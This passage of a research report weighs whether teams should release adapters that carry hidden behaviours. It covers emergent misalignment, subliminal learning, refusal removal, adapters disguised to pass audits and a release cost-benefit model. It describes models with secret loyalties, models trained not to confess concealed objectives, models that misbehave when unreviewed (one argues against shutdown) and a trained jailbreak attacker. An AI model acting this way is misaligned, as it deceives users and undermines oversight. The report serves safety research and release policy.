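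They repeated the comparison with a second random seed, which changes the random parts of training. Only two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and each had more than 200 billion weights. Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of AuditBench's base model, became significantly more misaligned with one seed.

Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models. This is less surprising because many of the test sentences concerned harm and human safety, which are close to the subject of the training. Only seven of the 12 also became less truthful on a separate test.

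Someone who receives a flawed adapter shouldn't assume that a little extra training will fix it. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that training on good answers to almost any kind of request brought the rate of misaligned responses close to zero. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. In their experiments, most of the apparent rapid recovery from further training disappeared once they controlled for response length. Domingues and colleagues also point out that some remedies produce models that pass the standard tests but still misbehave in particular contexts.

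Most of these experiments used plainly harmful training data, but Domingues and colleagues cite cases that started from innocuous examples, including aesthetic preferences. A model trained to be peppy may well be harmless in every other respect, but a team can't write a reliable description of it from the training data alone and has to test the finished model on subjects outside that data.

Before releasing the adapter, the team may also be able to limit how far the flaw spreads to the model's other behavior. In five of the seven training runs where insecure code caused emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid it by stopping training early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the intended flaw.

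### Merging it into another model

People merge public adapters to get several skills in one model. If one of the adapters is an unlabelled model organism, its hidden behaviour could enter a new model that has a different name and no reference to the original. This would happen only if the person merging didn't know what the adapter was and the behaviour survived the merge.

Aharon and colleagues tested what one bad ingredient can do, using an adapter that was merely mislabelled. A simple merge adds the changes from several adapters to the base weights:

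$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_t \Delta_t$$

On a test of school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.7% without adapters and 61.5% after a full-strength merge of four legitimate ones. Adding the hidden-objective adapter made for Llama 3 to the merge lowered the score to 38.1%. But when Aharon and colleagues compared the model's responses to ten short prompts with and without this adapter, the differences were within the range for legitimate adapters.

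A single faulty adapter can badly damage a merge and still pass a quick check. The comparison with a concealed objective is limited, because the mislabelled adapter reduced the model's ability, which a standard benchmark reveals at once, but a hidden preference needn't lower any score.

AuditBench's summed adapters give some reason to think that a hidden behaviour can survive addition, but the team trained the second adapter in each pair to work with the first. Adapters trained independently may interfere with each other. People also often merge adapters at reduced strength. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, Aharon and colleagues' four sound adapters left the mathematics score almost unchanged, at 70.5%. Halving the strength might also weaken a hidden behaviour, but they didn't test this.

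Whether a backdoor survives a merge also depends on how the adapter works. An ordinary merge would discard the switching mechanism in the TopKLoRA adapters, which might disable their backdoors.

### Disguising it as something useful

A malicious uploader could post a model organism under a new name with a description that promises, for example, better medical knowledge. This takes little effort, since the uploader writes the description and can edit the settings file. Aharon and colleagues acknowledge that false information could get an adapter through their basic checks, and they suggest also testing its content. An adapter whose behaviour depends on a trigger would probably look normal in one of these tests, the comparison on ten short prompts, unless a prompt happened to contain the trigger.

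A well-known model organism is a poor choice for this purpose because other people have the original and can compare digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Aharon and colleagues published the first part of the fingerprints for the adapters they considered, so that others could identify the exact files. Changing one number in the weights changes the fingerprint, so this check only catches unaltered copies. Comparing the weights themselves would reveal a lightly altered copy, but someone would first have to suspect which organism it came from.

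The concern about this route therefore rests on how easy the steps are. An attacker with some skill could train a new adapter to avoid the risk of someone recognizing the released one, so the release would mainly help people who couldn't or didn't want to train their own.

### Using its outputs to train other models

Developers often train one model on text written by another. This can pass on traits that aren't visible in the text, an effect that Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers in the requested format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model, the student, on the rest. The student came to prefer owls as well. Askin and colleagues note that students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher inherited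 its misalignment in the same way.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the transfer worked only if the teacher and student shared a base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a preference for owls that did not transfer between GPT-4.1 and a model from the Qwen family. Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that if two models start from the same weights, training one on the other's outputs moves its weights in a similar direction. Models that start from different weights have no such connection.

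Later work has weakened this condition but not removed it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small students on numbers from teachers that favoured a particular animal. They compared these students with controls trained on numbers from an unmodified model. The table gives the share of runs in which a student favoured the animal more than every control did and, for those runs, the median increase in the student's probability of naming the animal.

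| Relation between teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer doesn't strictly require a shared base model, but it is far stronger with one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between an OLMo and a Qwen model for three animals. Research adapters can easily share a base with other models, because teams build them on popular open-weight models that many other people also fine-tune.

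Fine-tuning with LoRA can make a student model more likely to pick up its teacher's traits. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with a rank-1 adapter. Direct questions could miss the transfer, because many students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal but still brought up the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.

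A preference for cats is much simpler than a concealed objective, so Dubiński and colleagues tested more complicated traits. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on its number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of those with male names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated in a chess game it could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

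In both cases the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the text alone. Anyone with the adapter can compute these probabilities, but someone with only the model's text can't. Text was enough for one of the other traits, as training on 11,000 ordinary answers from a teacher that was good at counting letters raised a student's accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. A team that withholds its weights but publishes thousands of innocuous transcripts might therefore still pass on a trait.

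These experiments show that subliminal learning can transmit conditional and dishonest behaviour, but not that it can transmit a concealed objective along with the trained tendency not to confess it. Dubiński and colleagues chose backdoors and cheating partly because subtler problems, such as secret loyalty to a person or government, are hard to elicit and measure. For harm to follow, someone would also have to generate a large amount of data with the adapted model, and someone else would have to train a related model on that data without knowing its source.

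### Practising against detectors

Someone who wanted a harmful model to pass an audit could practise on public model organisms. Because the hidden behaviour is known, they could alter the model, run a detection method on it and see whether the method still worked. Researchers do much the same thing to improve detection, and in AuditBench, stronger training against confession made the models harder to audit.

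The further claim that released organisms would help an evader much has only been argued, not tested. An evader could plant a behaviour in their own model and would know what it was just as well as if they had used a released one. They would still need the detection method to learn whether their changes had worked. Releasing auditing tools would therefore probably help an evader more than releasing the adapters, although a ready-made collection of adapters would save them some time.

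## How much does withholding the weights prevent?

Withholding an adapter prevents only the harm that wouldn't have happened without the adapter. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) calls this marginal risk, and defines it for open-weight models in general as the increase in the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. For example, an open model that gives accurate information about pathogens adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

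Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An analyst describes a specific threat, works out how much of that risk already exists, and identifies the current defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of how much risk the model adds, considers how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare open-weight models systematically with the existing alternatives.

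For a research adapter, the alternative is what a capable person could do with the published paper, any data and code the team has released, and an open-weight base model:

$$\text{marginal risk} = \mathbb{E}[\text{harm} \mid \text{weights released}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{harm} \mid \text{weights withheld}]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the expected amount, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If outsiders can readily make something equivalent, the second term is nearly as large as the first, and withholding the weights prevents very little.

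### What an outsider can already do

The easiest substitute for an adapter is a written instruction at the start of each conversation. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can tell it to flatter users or favour one government's interests, without showing users the instruction. Sheshadri and colleagues produced their demonstration conversations in much this way, by telling a model to play the part. An instructed model may be easier to expose, since nobody has trained it not to confess, and a copy of the weights doesn't include the instruction. But an instruction would probably be enough for someone who only wants to run a slanted chatbot on their own server.

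Training the behaviour into the weights is also cheap. Askin and colleagues trained adapters to give harmful advice, using 4,100 examples for each, and report that one training run took 20 to 75 minutes on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU). At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, the longest run would cost less than $4. They got the training data without special access, by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial Google model, to write ten questions at a time with confident but dangerous answers. They then used a smaller Gemini model to discard the pairs that weren't harmful or coherent enough.

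This figure covers only the computing time for one run. The models had 7 to 14 billion weights and misbehaved openly. Concealing an objective takes more work, because the makers have to find out how the model reveals it and train the model to stop. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues built an automated system that pressed each model to confess. A classifier picked out the confessions, another model rewrote them to remove the revealing parts, and the team trained a second adapter on the results. The paper describes each stage and the team released the code, so an outsider would not have to work out the method from scratch.

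### BadLlama and what has changed since

Gade, Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B to stop refusing harmful requests. In October 2023, they published their results in *BadLlama* but withheld the weights, the training data and the method because they were concerned that others could misuse them.

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did the same to the larger model with a LoRA adapter and explained their reasoning more fully. They withheld the weights because someone might misuse their model directly, and withheld the dataset and exact method because someone might repeat the work and misuse the result.

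Even then, a substitute was available, because another developer had already posted WizardLM-uncensored, a version of Llama 2 13B trained without safety guardrails. On a test of 520 harmful instructions, the original Llama 2-Chat refused 99% of the time, WizardLM-uncensored 13% and BadLlama 2%. Human raters also found BadLlama's answers more helpful. Because a fairly compliant model was already public, releasing BadLlama would have added much less risk than if Meta's original had been the only alternative.

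That difference has since shrunk further. By July 2024, Volkov could remove the refusals from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50 (*Badllama 3*, 2024). He also pointed out that a good public version without refusals had appeared 20 days after the model's release. If he had made the first one and kept it private, he would have delayed public access by less than three weeks.

One of the methods he tested needs no training at all. It runs the model on harmful and harmless instructions and takes the difference between the average activations. Scaled to length one, this gives a direction $\hat{r}$ associated with refusing, and the method removes that direction from the activations $h$ throughout the model:

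$$h \leftarrow h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}h$$

In late 2025 a free tool called Heretic reduced this kind of procedure to a single command. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) estimates that people posted about 89 new models without refusals on Hugging Face each month before Heretic appeared and about 338 a month afterward. For January 2024 to early March 2026, it counted 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies, most of them repackaged to run on ordinary computers.

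Including merged models and harmful datasets, the total is 12,360 repositories. This is less than 0.5% of the 2,669,509 public model repositories that *Learning From the Best* (2026) found on the site at the end of February 2026, but it is far more than anyone looking for such a model needs. The count is approximate because 10a Labs used a language model to classify the repositories, and no human checked the results.

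Use is harder to measure than supply. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 such models and reports an average of 15,461 downloads each. But one of them, Mistral 7B v0.1, accounts for 20 million downloads, about 11% of the total. Volkov lists Mistral 7B among the models that never had safety training, so many people who downloaded it may have wanted an ordinary base model to fine-tune.

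The software people build is better evidence of use. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend models without refusals. It classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. This shows some people want these models for harmful ends, but not how much harm has resulted.

Withholding a BadLlama made today from a popular open-weight model would prevent almost nothing. The original paper's concern about future models has held up better. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports that larger Llama 3 models had more dangerous capabilities than smaller ones once their safeguards were removed. That risk comes mainly from the public base model, and a small adapter that anyone can recreate in an hour adds little to it.

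This conclusion doesn't directly apply to concealed objectives. A model without refusals does what its user asks, including harmful things, whereas a model with a concealed objective works against its user, so thousands of models without refusals are no substitute for one with a concealed objective. The method above doesn't provide a substitute either, because it removes a behaviour the model already has and can't install a new one. Someone without the weights could instead instruct a model to pursue a concealed objective, train one to do so, or use the model organisms that other teams have already released.

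### What a finished adapter adds

Retraining is a substitute only for people who want the flawed model. Someone who deploys a model organism by accident, because a copy has lost its description, would never have trained one. If the team withholds the file, this person can't come across it, however easy it is to train another. (A stranger might recreate the adapter and mislabel it, but this is much less likely than a stranger mislabelling a copy.) Kapoor and colleagues' framework is about deliberate misuse, so an analysis that follows it closely would miss the harm that withholding prevents most reliably.

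Withholding can also stop some deliberate misuse, because many people who could load an adapter couldn't make a good one. Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar barrier with images. People have long used Photoshop to make sexual images of others without their consent, but this took skill. Once somebody shares a model fine-tuned to produce images of a particular person, people with no expertise can do it easily. Kapoor and colleagues think it is too late to stop the spread of general image models, which can run on a phone, but that a crackdown on the fine-tuned versions is feasible and warranted. An adapter with a harmful payload is similarly a specialized addition to a base model whose weights are already public.

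There is some evidence that convenience affects how much people use a model, even when they could get something similar with more effort. The number of new GitHub applications built on models without refusals rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The growth picked up in mid-2025, as Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command, was maturing. 10a Labs points out that this was before Heretic increased the supply of models. One family of models, Dolphin, powers 30% of the applications, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to its place in Ollama's catalogue.

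The timing is only a correlation, and people seek out these models, whereas few people are looking for a chatbot that secretly works against its users. Still, the pattern counts against the assumption that a freely available recipe is as good as a finished model.

A finished adapter also saves its user the trial and error of training one. Sheshadri and colleagues tested every AuditBench model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its hidden behaviour and 50 prompts designed to make it disclose that behaviour. Someone who starts from the paper alone may train several versions that either don't show the behaviour or disclose it immediately.

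The training data can be another obstacle. AuditBench's demonstration conversations came from a "helpful-only" Claude, a version that lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic doesn't offer this version to the public, so an outsider would have to use another model. This might matter little for flattery, which an ordinary chat model would probably act out. For a payload that commercial models refuse to demonstrate, the outsider could use a public model that doesn't refuse, though its conversations might be less convincing. Askin and colleagues' success with Gemini suggests that this obstacle is often small.

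Once the team publishes the training conversations, others no longer have to create their own. If the team also publishes its training code, withholding the weights still prevents accidents and deters people who can't run a training script. It does little to stop anyone who can, which is why Lermen and colleagues treated the data and method as a separate risk.

Publishing code can add a risk that publishing the adapter doesn't. An adapter has one hidden behaviour, and the researchers who chose it probably tried to keep it fairly harmless. If the code can install any behaviour from a description, its users can choose a harmful one.

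### A worked example with three adapters

Kapoor and colleagues note that their framework doesn't provide a way to weigh the benefits of release against the marginal risk. A simple calculation can do this, at least roughly. For each level of access $a$, let

$$V_a = B_a - p_a\,s\,h$$

$V_a$ is the net value of sharing the adapter at that level, compared with publishing the paper alone. $B_a$ is the research benefit. $p_a$ is the probability that the file leads to a harmful incident, and $h$ is the harm it would do, in the same units as $B_a$. $s$ is the share of that risk that wouldn't exist without the file. If everyone who might misuse the file could easily train a replacement, and nobody would deploy it by accident, $s$ would be close to zero.

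Suppose a team has three adapters. The first prints a harmless phrase when it sees a trigger, the second flatters users, and the third encourages users to commit violence. All the numbers here are illustrative. To keep the comparison simple, the benefits and probabilities are the same for all three:

| | Open | Gated | Individual agreement | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research benefit $B_a$ | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
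| Chance of an incident $p_a$ | 20% | 10% | 2% | 0% |

Let $s$ be 50%, and let the harm $h$ be 1 for the phrase, 60 for the flattery and 1,000 for the violence. For the flattering adapter, open release is worth $10 - 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 60 = 4$. The other values follow in the same way, with the best option for each adapter in bold:

| Adapter | Open | Gated | Individual agreement | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
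| Harmless phrase | **9.9** | 7.95 | 4.99 | 0 |
| Flattery | 4 | **5** | 4.4 | 0 |
| Violence | −90 | −42 | −5 | **0** |

The team should release the first adapter openly, put the second behind a gate and withhold the third. But these answers aren't equally secure. Since $s$ and $h$ appear only as a product, the team can work out where each answer changes. Moving from a gate to open release gains 2 units of benefit and adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an incident, so the two options are equal when $0.1 \times sh = 2$, or $sh = 20$. The full set of ranges is:

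| Value of $sh$ | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below 20 | Open |
| 20 to 37.5 | Gated |
| 37.5 to 250 | Individual agreement |
| Above 250 | Withheld |

The harmless phrase has an $sh$ of 0.5, and open release would still be best even if the team had underestimated the harm by a factor of nearly 40. Flattery has an $sh$ of 30, and much smaller errors would change the best option. The team should release that adapter openly if $sh$ is a little over a third lower, and share it only by agreement if $sh$ is a little over a quarter higher. The violent adapter has an $sh$ of 500, and halving it would make sharing with selected researchers as good as withholding.

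The example also assumes that a gate halves the 20% chance of an incident. If approved users repost the file and the chance doesn't fall, a gate is worse than open release for every adapter, because it reduces the benefit without preventing any incidents. Individual agreement then becomes the best choice for the flattering adapter, at 4.4 compared with 4 for open release.

A larger research benefit can also make sharing worthwhile. Sharing the violent adapter by agreement causes 10 units of expected harm, so it would be worthwhile if the selected researchers gained more than 10 units from it instead of 5. This could happen if the adapter were the only realistic test of a method for catching dangerous models. But if outsiders could learn most of what they need by querying a model on the team's own servers, the benefit of sharing the file would be smaller than the table lists.

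The share $s$ has the largest effect on the result for the violent adapter and is the easiest input to misuse. Individual agreement is best when $s$ is 10%, with a value of 3, but open release is best when $s$ is 1%, with a value of 8. A team that believes the adapter is trivial to recreate could therefore justify posting a model that encourages violence, so it should first ask why $s$ is so low.

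Suppose the reason is that the team has already published its data and code. In the original example, openly releasing the violent adapter's weights raises the chance of an incident by 10 percentage points over publishing the paper alone, which adds 100 units of expected harm. Now suppose that publishing the data and code raises that chance by 8 points, and that the same people would use either route. Adding the weights then raises it by only 2 more points, which adds 20 units of expected harm. This is what $s = 10\%$ means here, and the calculation now favours giving the weights to selected researchers. But the team caused the other 80 units of expected harm by publishing the data and code. It should have compared the possible combinations of paper, data, code and weights before releasing any of them.

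If $s$ is low because other people have independently released similar adapters, the argument for release is much stronger, since the team's decision has little effect. That effect can also change over time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a comparison made at release doesn't settle how much harm a model could do later, because people may fine-tune it further or find new ways to misuse it. Substitutes may also appear, as one did for Llama 3 within 20 days, which would reduce the marginal risk. However, many people want to remove a popular chat model's refusals, while perhaps nobody else is trying to build a given model organism, so withholding it could delay misuse for much longer.

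$p_a$ is the hardest input to estimate. Existing surveys show that people mislabel adapters and that some people build malicious software on open models, but neither finding is enough to estimate the probability that a particular research adapter will cause harm. A team can try a wide range of values instead. If the chance of an incident is ten times lower at every level of access, the best option is open release for the flattering adapter (9.4) and sharing by agreement for the violent one (4). The best option for the harmless phrase stays the same.

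## What have research teams chosen, from open release to withholding?

Anyone can download AuditBench, the replication of the 2025 auditing game, and the sandbagging models. Other teams have put similar models behind an access form, left out part of the description, or published a paper but withheld the weights. These decisions only loosely track how harmful a file's payload is and how hard it is to find substitutes, the two factors that would lead to tighter restrictions if teams weighed harm against research benefit.

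### The Secret Loyalties challenge models

A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of one person, organisation or cause (its principal) and otherwise behaves like an ordinary assistant. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits mostly missed such loyalties, even when the auditors knew who the principal was.

By July 2026, other people could try to find a secret loyalty. In *Alamerton/sl-organism-a-7b*, the Hugging Face user Alamerton asks participants in the Secret Loyalties detection challenge to work out whether a model has a secret loyalty and, if so, what activates it and what the model then does. Alamerton gives no further detail because participants are meant to find it themselves. According to the access notice, the model "may contain" a covert behaviour, so it might not have a loyalty at all. A second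 model, *sl-organism-c-7b*, has an identical notice. Alamerton doesn't specify whether these are the models from the paper, although the username suggests a connection to its first author, Alfie Lamerton.

To get the files, a visitor must log in, agree to share contact information and accept the conditions. The notice limits access to "Secret Loyalties challenge participants and safety researchers" and tells them not to deploy the model. The description below also says the model is not for deployment.

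Alamerton doesn't explain who counts as a safety researcher or mention reviewing requests. The wording could describe either a system that admits people as soon as they accept the conditions or one in which the owner approves each person. The restriction depends on visitors being honest about who they are if approval is automatic, and on how carefully the owner checks strangers if it is manual.

Both are complete fine-tuned models rather than separate adapters, so users can't switch the fine-tuning off. The pages list 8 billion weights at two bytes each, or about 16 GB. Alamerton names the original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so participants can download it too and compare its weights and activations with those of the fine-tuned model.

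The warning is vague because the challenge depends on keeping the payload secret. Someone deciding how careful to be with a copy would want to know whether the payload is a slight preference or encouragement to commit violence, but including that information on the page would give participants the answer.

### Why 3,363 downloads are not 3,363 people

On 27 July 2026, the first model's page listed 3,363 downloads in the previous month. This is a poor guide to how many people have the model, because software that loads a model by name normally downloads the files again on each new computer. Researchers who rent processors by the hour may start with a new computer every session, and automated tests can also download the files repeatedly. If 168 people each loaded the model on 20 new computers, they would account for 3,360 downloads.

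The number could also be too low, since one person can download the model and give it to a whole team.

The second model's page listed 1,562 downloads on 31 July, less than half as many as the first model's. The two models had the same purpose and conditions, so the same people probably downloaded both, and adding the two figures would count many of them twice. Some may have started with the first model and never reached the second, or loaded the first more often while getting their code to work.

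Neither figure shows how many people accepted the conditions, how many were really safety researchers, or whether anyone ignored the warning and deployed a model. According to both pages, no inference provider (a company that runs models for customers through Hugging Face) was offering the model, but this rules out only one route to deployment.

### Ten open adapters with unnamed principals

xero91, in *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, made a different choice with ten adapters from a Secret Loyalties hackathon held by the research organisation Apart Research. The adapters are for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Four are loyal to nation-states, two to corporations, two to ideologies or movements, one to a political leader and one to an executive of an AI company. In the right conditions, each adapter slants its answers on a narrow topic towards its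 principal's position without disclosing the loyalty.

The page has no access form. It supplies the few lines of code needed to load an adapter and links to the full training code. But the ten principals are real, and xero91 says their identities are "deliberately not disclosed anywhere in this release."

The project's purpose helps explain this combination. xero91 wanted to know whether a detector that recognises one kind of loyalty, such as loyalty to a corporation, also recognises others. Testing a detector that reads activations requires the weights but not the names. Each loyal adapter comes with a control that xero91 trained in the same way but without a loyalty. A detector that only picks up general traces of fine-tuning should respond to both adapters, and researchers would notice the mistake.

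xero91 doesn't give a reason for leaving the names out. Doing so keeps the test blind for other researchers, and it avoids publicly linking a real government or company to a model that secretly promotes it. It might also deter some deliberate misuse. A propagandist for a particular country would have to find out which of the four nation-state adapters favours it, if any of them does. They could ask each adapter and its control about likely countries and compare the answers, so the names may not be hard to discover.

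Hiding the principal's name doesn't change what the adapter does, though. In xero91's tests, the adapters showed their loyalty in 50% to 100% of the cases meant to activate it, and they would do the same for someone who had deployed one by accident. Not knowing the principal would leave that person worse off, because they wouldn't know which answers to distrust. Black-box tests might not help them much, since the highest detection rate xero91 reports was only 20% for two of the adapters and 80% for the easiest to detect.

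### Three papers that held something back

Three papers from 2026 describe fine-tuned models but don't offer all of them for download. Each paper explains why in the checklist that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors to complete, but the explanations have little in common.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, fine-tuned models so that researchers could forecast their worst failures from a small test. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret while users tried to extract it. The resulting adapters have no hidden objective, and if anything they make the models safer. One model with 4 billion weights leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies before this training and never leaked it afterward.

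Schwarzer and Niekum released their code but not the adapters. They wrote that their published settings "are sufficient to regenerate them" and didn't mention misuse as a reason for withholding them. They also noted that the adapters reduce unwanted outputs and don't add new capabilities. Regenerating one of the smallest adapters takes 8 to 24 hours on a high-end GPU, or $24 to $72 at $3 an hour. Withholding the adapters therefore makes other researchers spend some time and money without clearly protecting anyone.

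Schwarzer and Niekum also withheld the prompts they had optimised to extract the password from the original model. They give the same reason for withholding the prompts and the adapters, although the prompts are closer to an attack tool.

Kane and colleagues, who developed the test that uses limited fine-tuning to detect hidden behaviours, state a much firmer policy. They write that any models with a high risk of misuse "have not been and will not be publicly released", but they don't name any such models. They answered the conference's question with "N/A", which the conference defines as meaning that the paper poses no such risks. Their general promise therefore doesn't show that they thought their own models were dangerous.

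They had trained five model organisms from Qwen3-8B. These behave well unless their opening instruction indicates that nobody will review the replies. In that case, one praises faulty reasoning, one fails to mention an obvious danger, one stops partway through its task, one argues against being shut down, and one recommends quick fixes that do harm in the long run. A company that deployed one of these by mistake would see the flaw only if its own instructions indicated that nobody would review the replies.

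Kane and colleagues provide all the code and data for their experiments in the paper's supplement. Training one of the model organisms took 80 to 150 minutes on a single GPU, so at $3 an hour a replacement would cost no more than $7.50. Withholding the adapters would therefore do little except prevent accidents.

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) posed a more obvious safety problem. The researchers trained an attacker model, which rewrites harmful requests so that a chat model will answer them, against a defender model, which learns to refuse. They released the defender, the code and an archive of attacks with operational details removed. The original archive is available only to people who accept a non-misuse agreement. The researchers didn't release the attacker's weights, which they describe as "withheld for safety."

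They gave the attacker 600 harmful requests to rewrite and tried the results on four models that it hadn't trained against. On average it obtained an unsafe answer 67.7% of the time, compared with 33.5% for an untrained attacker and 47.3% for the best attacker from an earlier method. Training raised its success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, from 24.7% to 65.0%. The archive is also sensitive, because it contains successful attacks for all 120 combinations of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack.

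The attacker would also be harder to recreate than one of Kane and colleagues' adapters. Yu and colleagues' paper describes the training method in full, but they used a machine with eight high-end GPUs, and their list of released code includes training code for the defender but not for the attacker. Withholding the weights therefore hinders someone who has the paper but little computing power. It also hinders research, because outsiders can test the released defender but can't check the claims about the attacker without training their own.

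The attacker model has no concealed objective and its output is rewritten attacks, so hardly anyone would deploy it by mistake as an ordinary assistant. The danger comes almost entirely from deliberate misuse. A secretly loyal model is also dangerous to people who mean no harm. Alamerton's warning against deployment can help those people, but someone who wants to deceive the public would ignore it.

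### The decisions compared

The table sets these cases beside three earlier ones: AuditBench, the TopKLoRA adapters and BadLlama.

| Artifact | Base model | Payload | Released | Held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 hidden behaviours, mostly mild | Models, data and code | Almost nothing | To test auditing methods |
| TopKLoRA adapters | Gemma 2 2B | A hostile sentence after a trigger | Adapters, trigger and payload | Nothing listed | Research on a harmless payload |
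| Ten loyalty adapters (xero91) | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Slanted answers on a narrow topic | Adapters, controls and code | Names of the principals | None for omitting the names |
| Challenge models (Alamerton) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Undisclosed, possibly none | Complete models, behind an access form | Whether there is a loyalty, and its details | Finding it is the exercise |
| Five model organisms (Kane and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Mild faults when nobody reviews replies | Code and data | Any high-risk models, none named | High risk of misuse |
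| Password adapters (Schwarzer and Niekum) | Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | None; they reduce leaks | Code | Adapters and attack prompts | Others can regenerate them |
| Attacker model (Yu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 | Rewrites harmful requests to defeat refusals | Defender, code and sanitised archive | Attacker weights; full archive needs an agreement | Safety |
| BadLlama | Llama 2-Chat 13B | Complies with harmful requests | Results | Weights, data and method | Others could misuse them |

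The last two columns show why missing weights aren't good evidence that a team considered them dangerous. Yu and colleagues withheld a particular model for safety, but it has no concealed objective. Kane and colleagues studied hidden behaviours, but their promise doesn't identify a model. Schwarzer and Niekum identify the adapters they kept and give convenience as the reason. None of the three teams reports withholding a particular adapter because it had a concealed objective.

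The table also mixes two kinds of secrecy. Gade and colleagues and Yu and colleagues withheld weights from people who might misuse them, while Alamerton and xero91 shared weights but withheld information that would help someone understand them. Withholding that information can be useful for testing detectors, but it provides little protection against misuse and can make an accident worse.

### Does the severity of the payload explain the choices?

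In the clearest cases, the decision to release or withhold matches how much harm the weights could do. Anyone can download an adapter that repeats a hostile sentence, but the BadLlama and attacker-model teams withheld weights that would help people do harm.

The other cases fit less well. Schwarzer and Niekum withheld adapters that have no harmful payload. Sheshadri and colleagues released the AuditBench models for anyone to download, including some that invent citations and some that try to form an emotional bond with users. Kane and colleagues listed only code and data, though the faults in their model organisms could do about as much harm. AuditBench's pro-Russian model and xero91's nation-state adapters are both open and have similar payloads, but only the AuditBench team named the country.

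The challenge models don't show whether a severe payload rules out sharing, because their payload is undisclosed. Lamerton and Roger's models, from the related paper, have a severe payload. In narrow circumstances, they encourage users to take extreme and harmful actions that would benefit a particular politician, whom the paper doesn't name. Lamerton and Roger still encourage other researchers to use the models to test white-box methods, so they evidently didn't think a severe payload ruled out all sharing.

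The base model's capability doesn't explain the pattern either. There is more reason to withhold adapters for a more capable model, because it is more useful to a deceiver and more likely to end up in a product. But the largest models in the table, AuditBench's, are among the most openly released, and Schwarzer and Niekum withheld adapters for models with as few as 0.6 billion weights.

A better explanation is that teams chose according to what they needed other people to do. AuditBench, the challenge models and xero91's adapters exist so that others can test detectors on them, and withholding the weights would defeat that purpose. The three papers whose teams withheld something mainly contribute a method, which readers can use without the particular models the teams trained. Yu and colleagues divided their release in roughly this way, publishing the defender, which was the point of the work,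 and withholding the attacker they had used to train it.

This explanation is based on the eight projects in the table, which are not a random sample. It also doesn't explain why Alamerton used an access form and xero91 didn't, even though both wanted outsiders to work with the weights. Alamerton's models are larger, their payload may be worse, and the organiser of a challenge might want participants' contact details for ordinary reasons. Any of these could be why Alamerton used the form, but Alamerton doesn't give a reason.

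Severity may also have its main effect before a team has anything to release. Researchers who plan to publish a benchmark can choose mild behaviours for it, and openly released adapters will then tend to be mild even if nobody weighs the harm before release. Schwarzer and Niekum, for example, used the password game instead of repeating an earlier experiment on hazardous materials, because repeating it would have required them to release material that others might misuse. Their adapters therefore contained little that needed to be withheld.

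## What can gates, licences and platform rules enforce?

The access form for the Secret Loyalties challenge models is a standard Hugging Face feature that any team can switch on. It only controls who can download files from the page where it is switched on. Once someone has the files, the team has to rely on its licence, which somebody would have to enforce, and on Hugging Face's rules, which cover only copies on Hugging Face.

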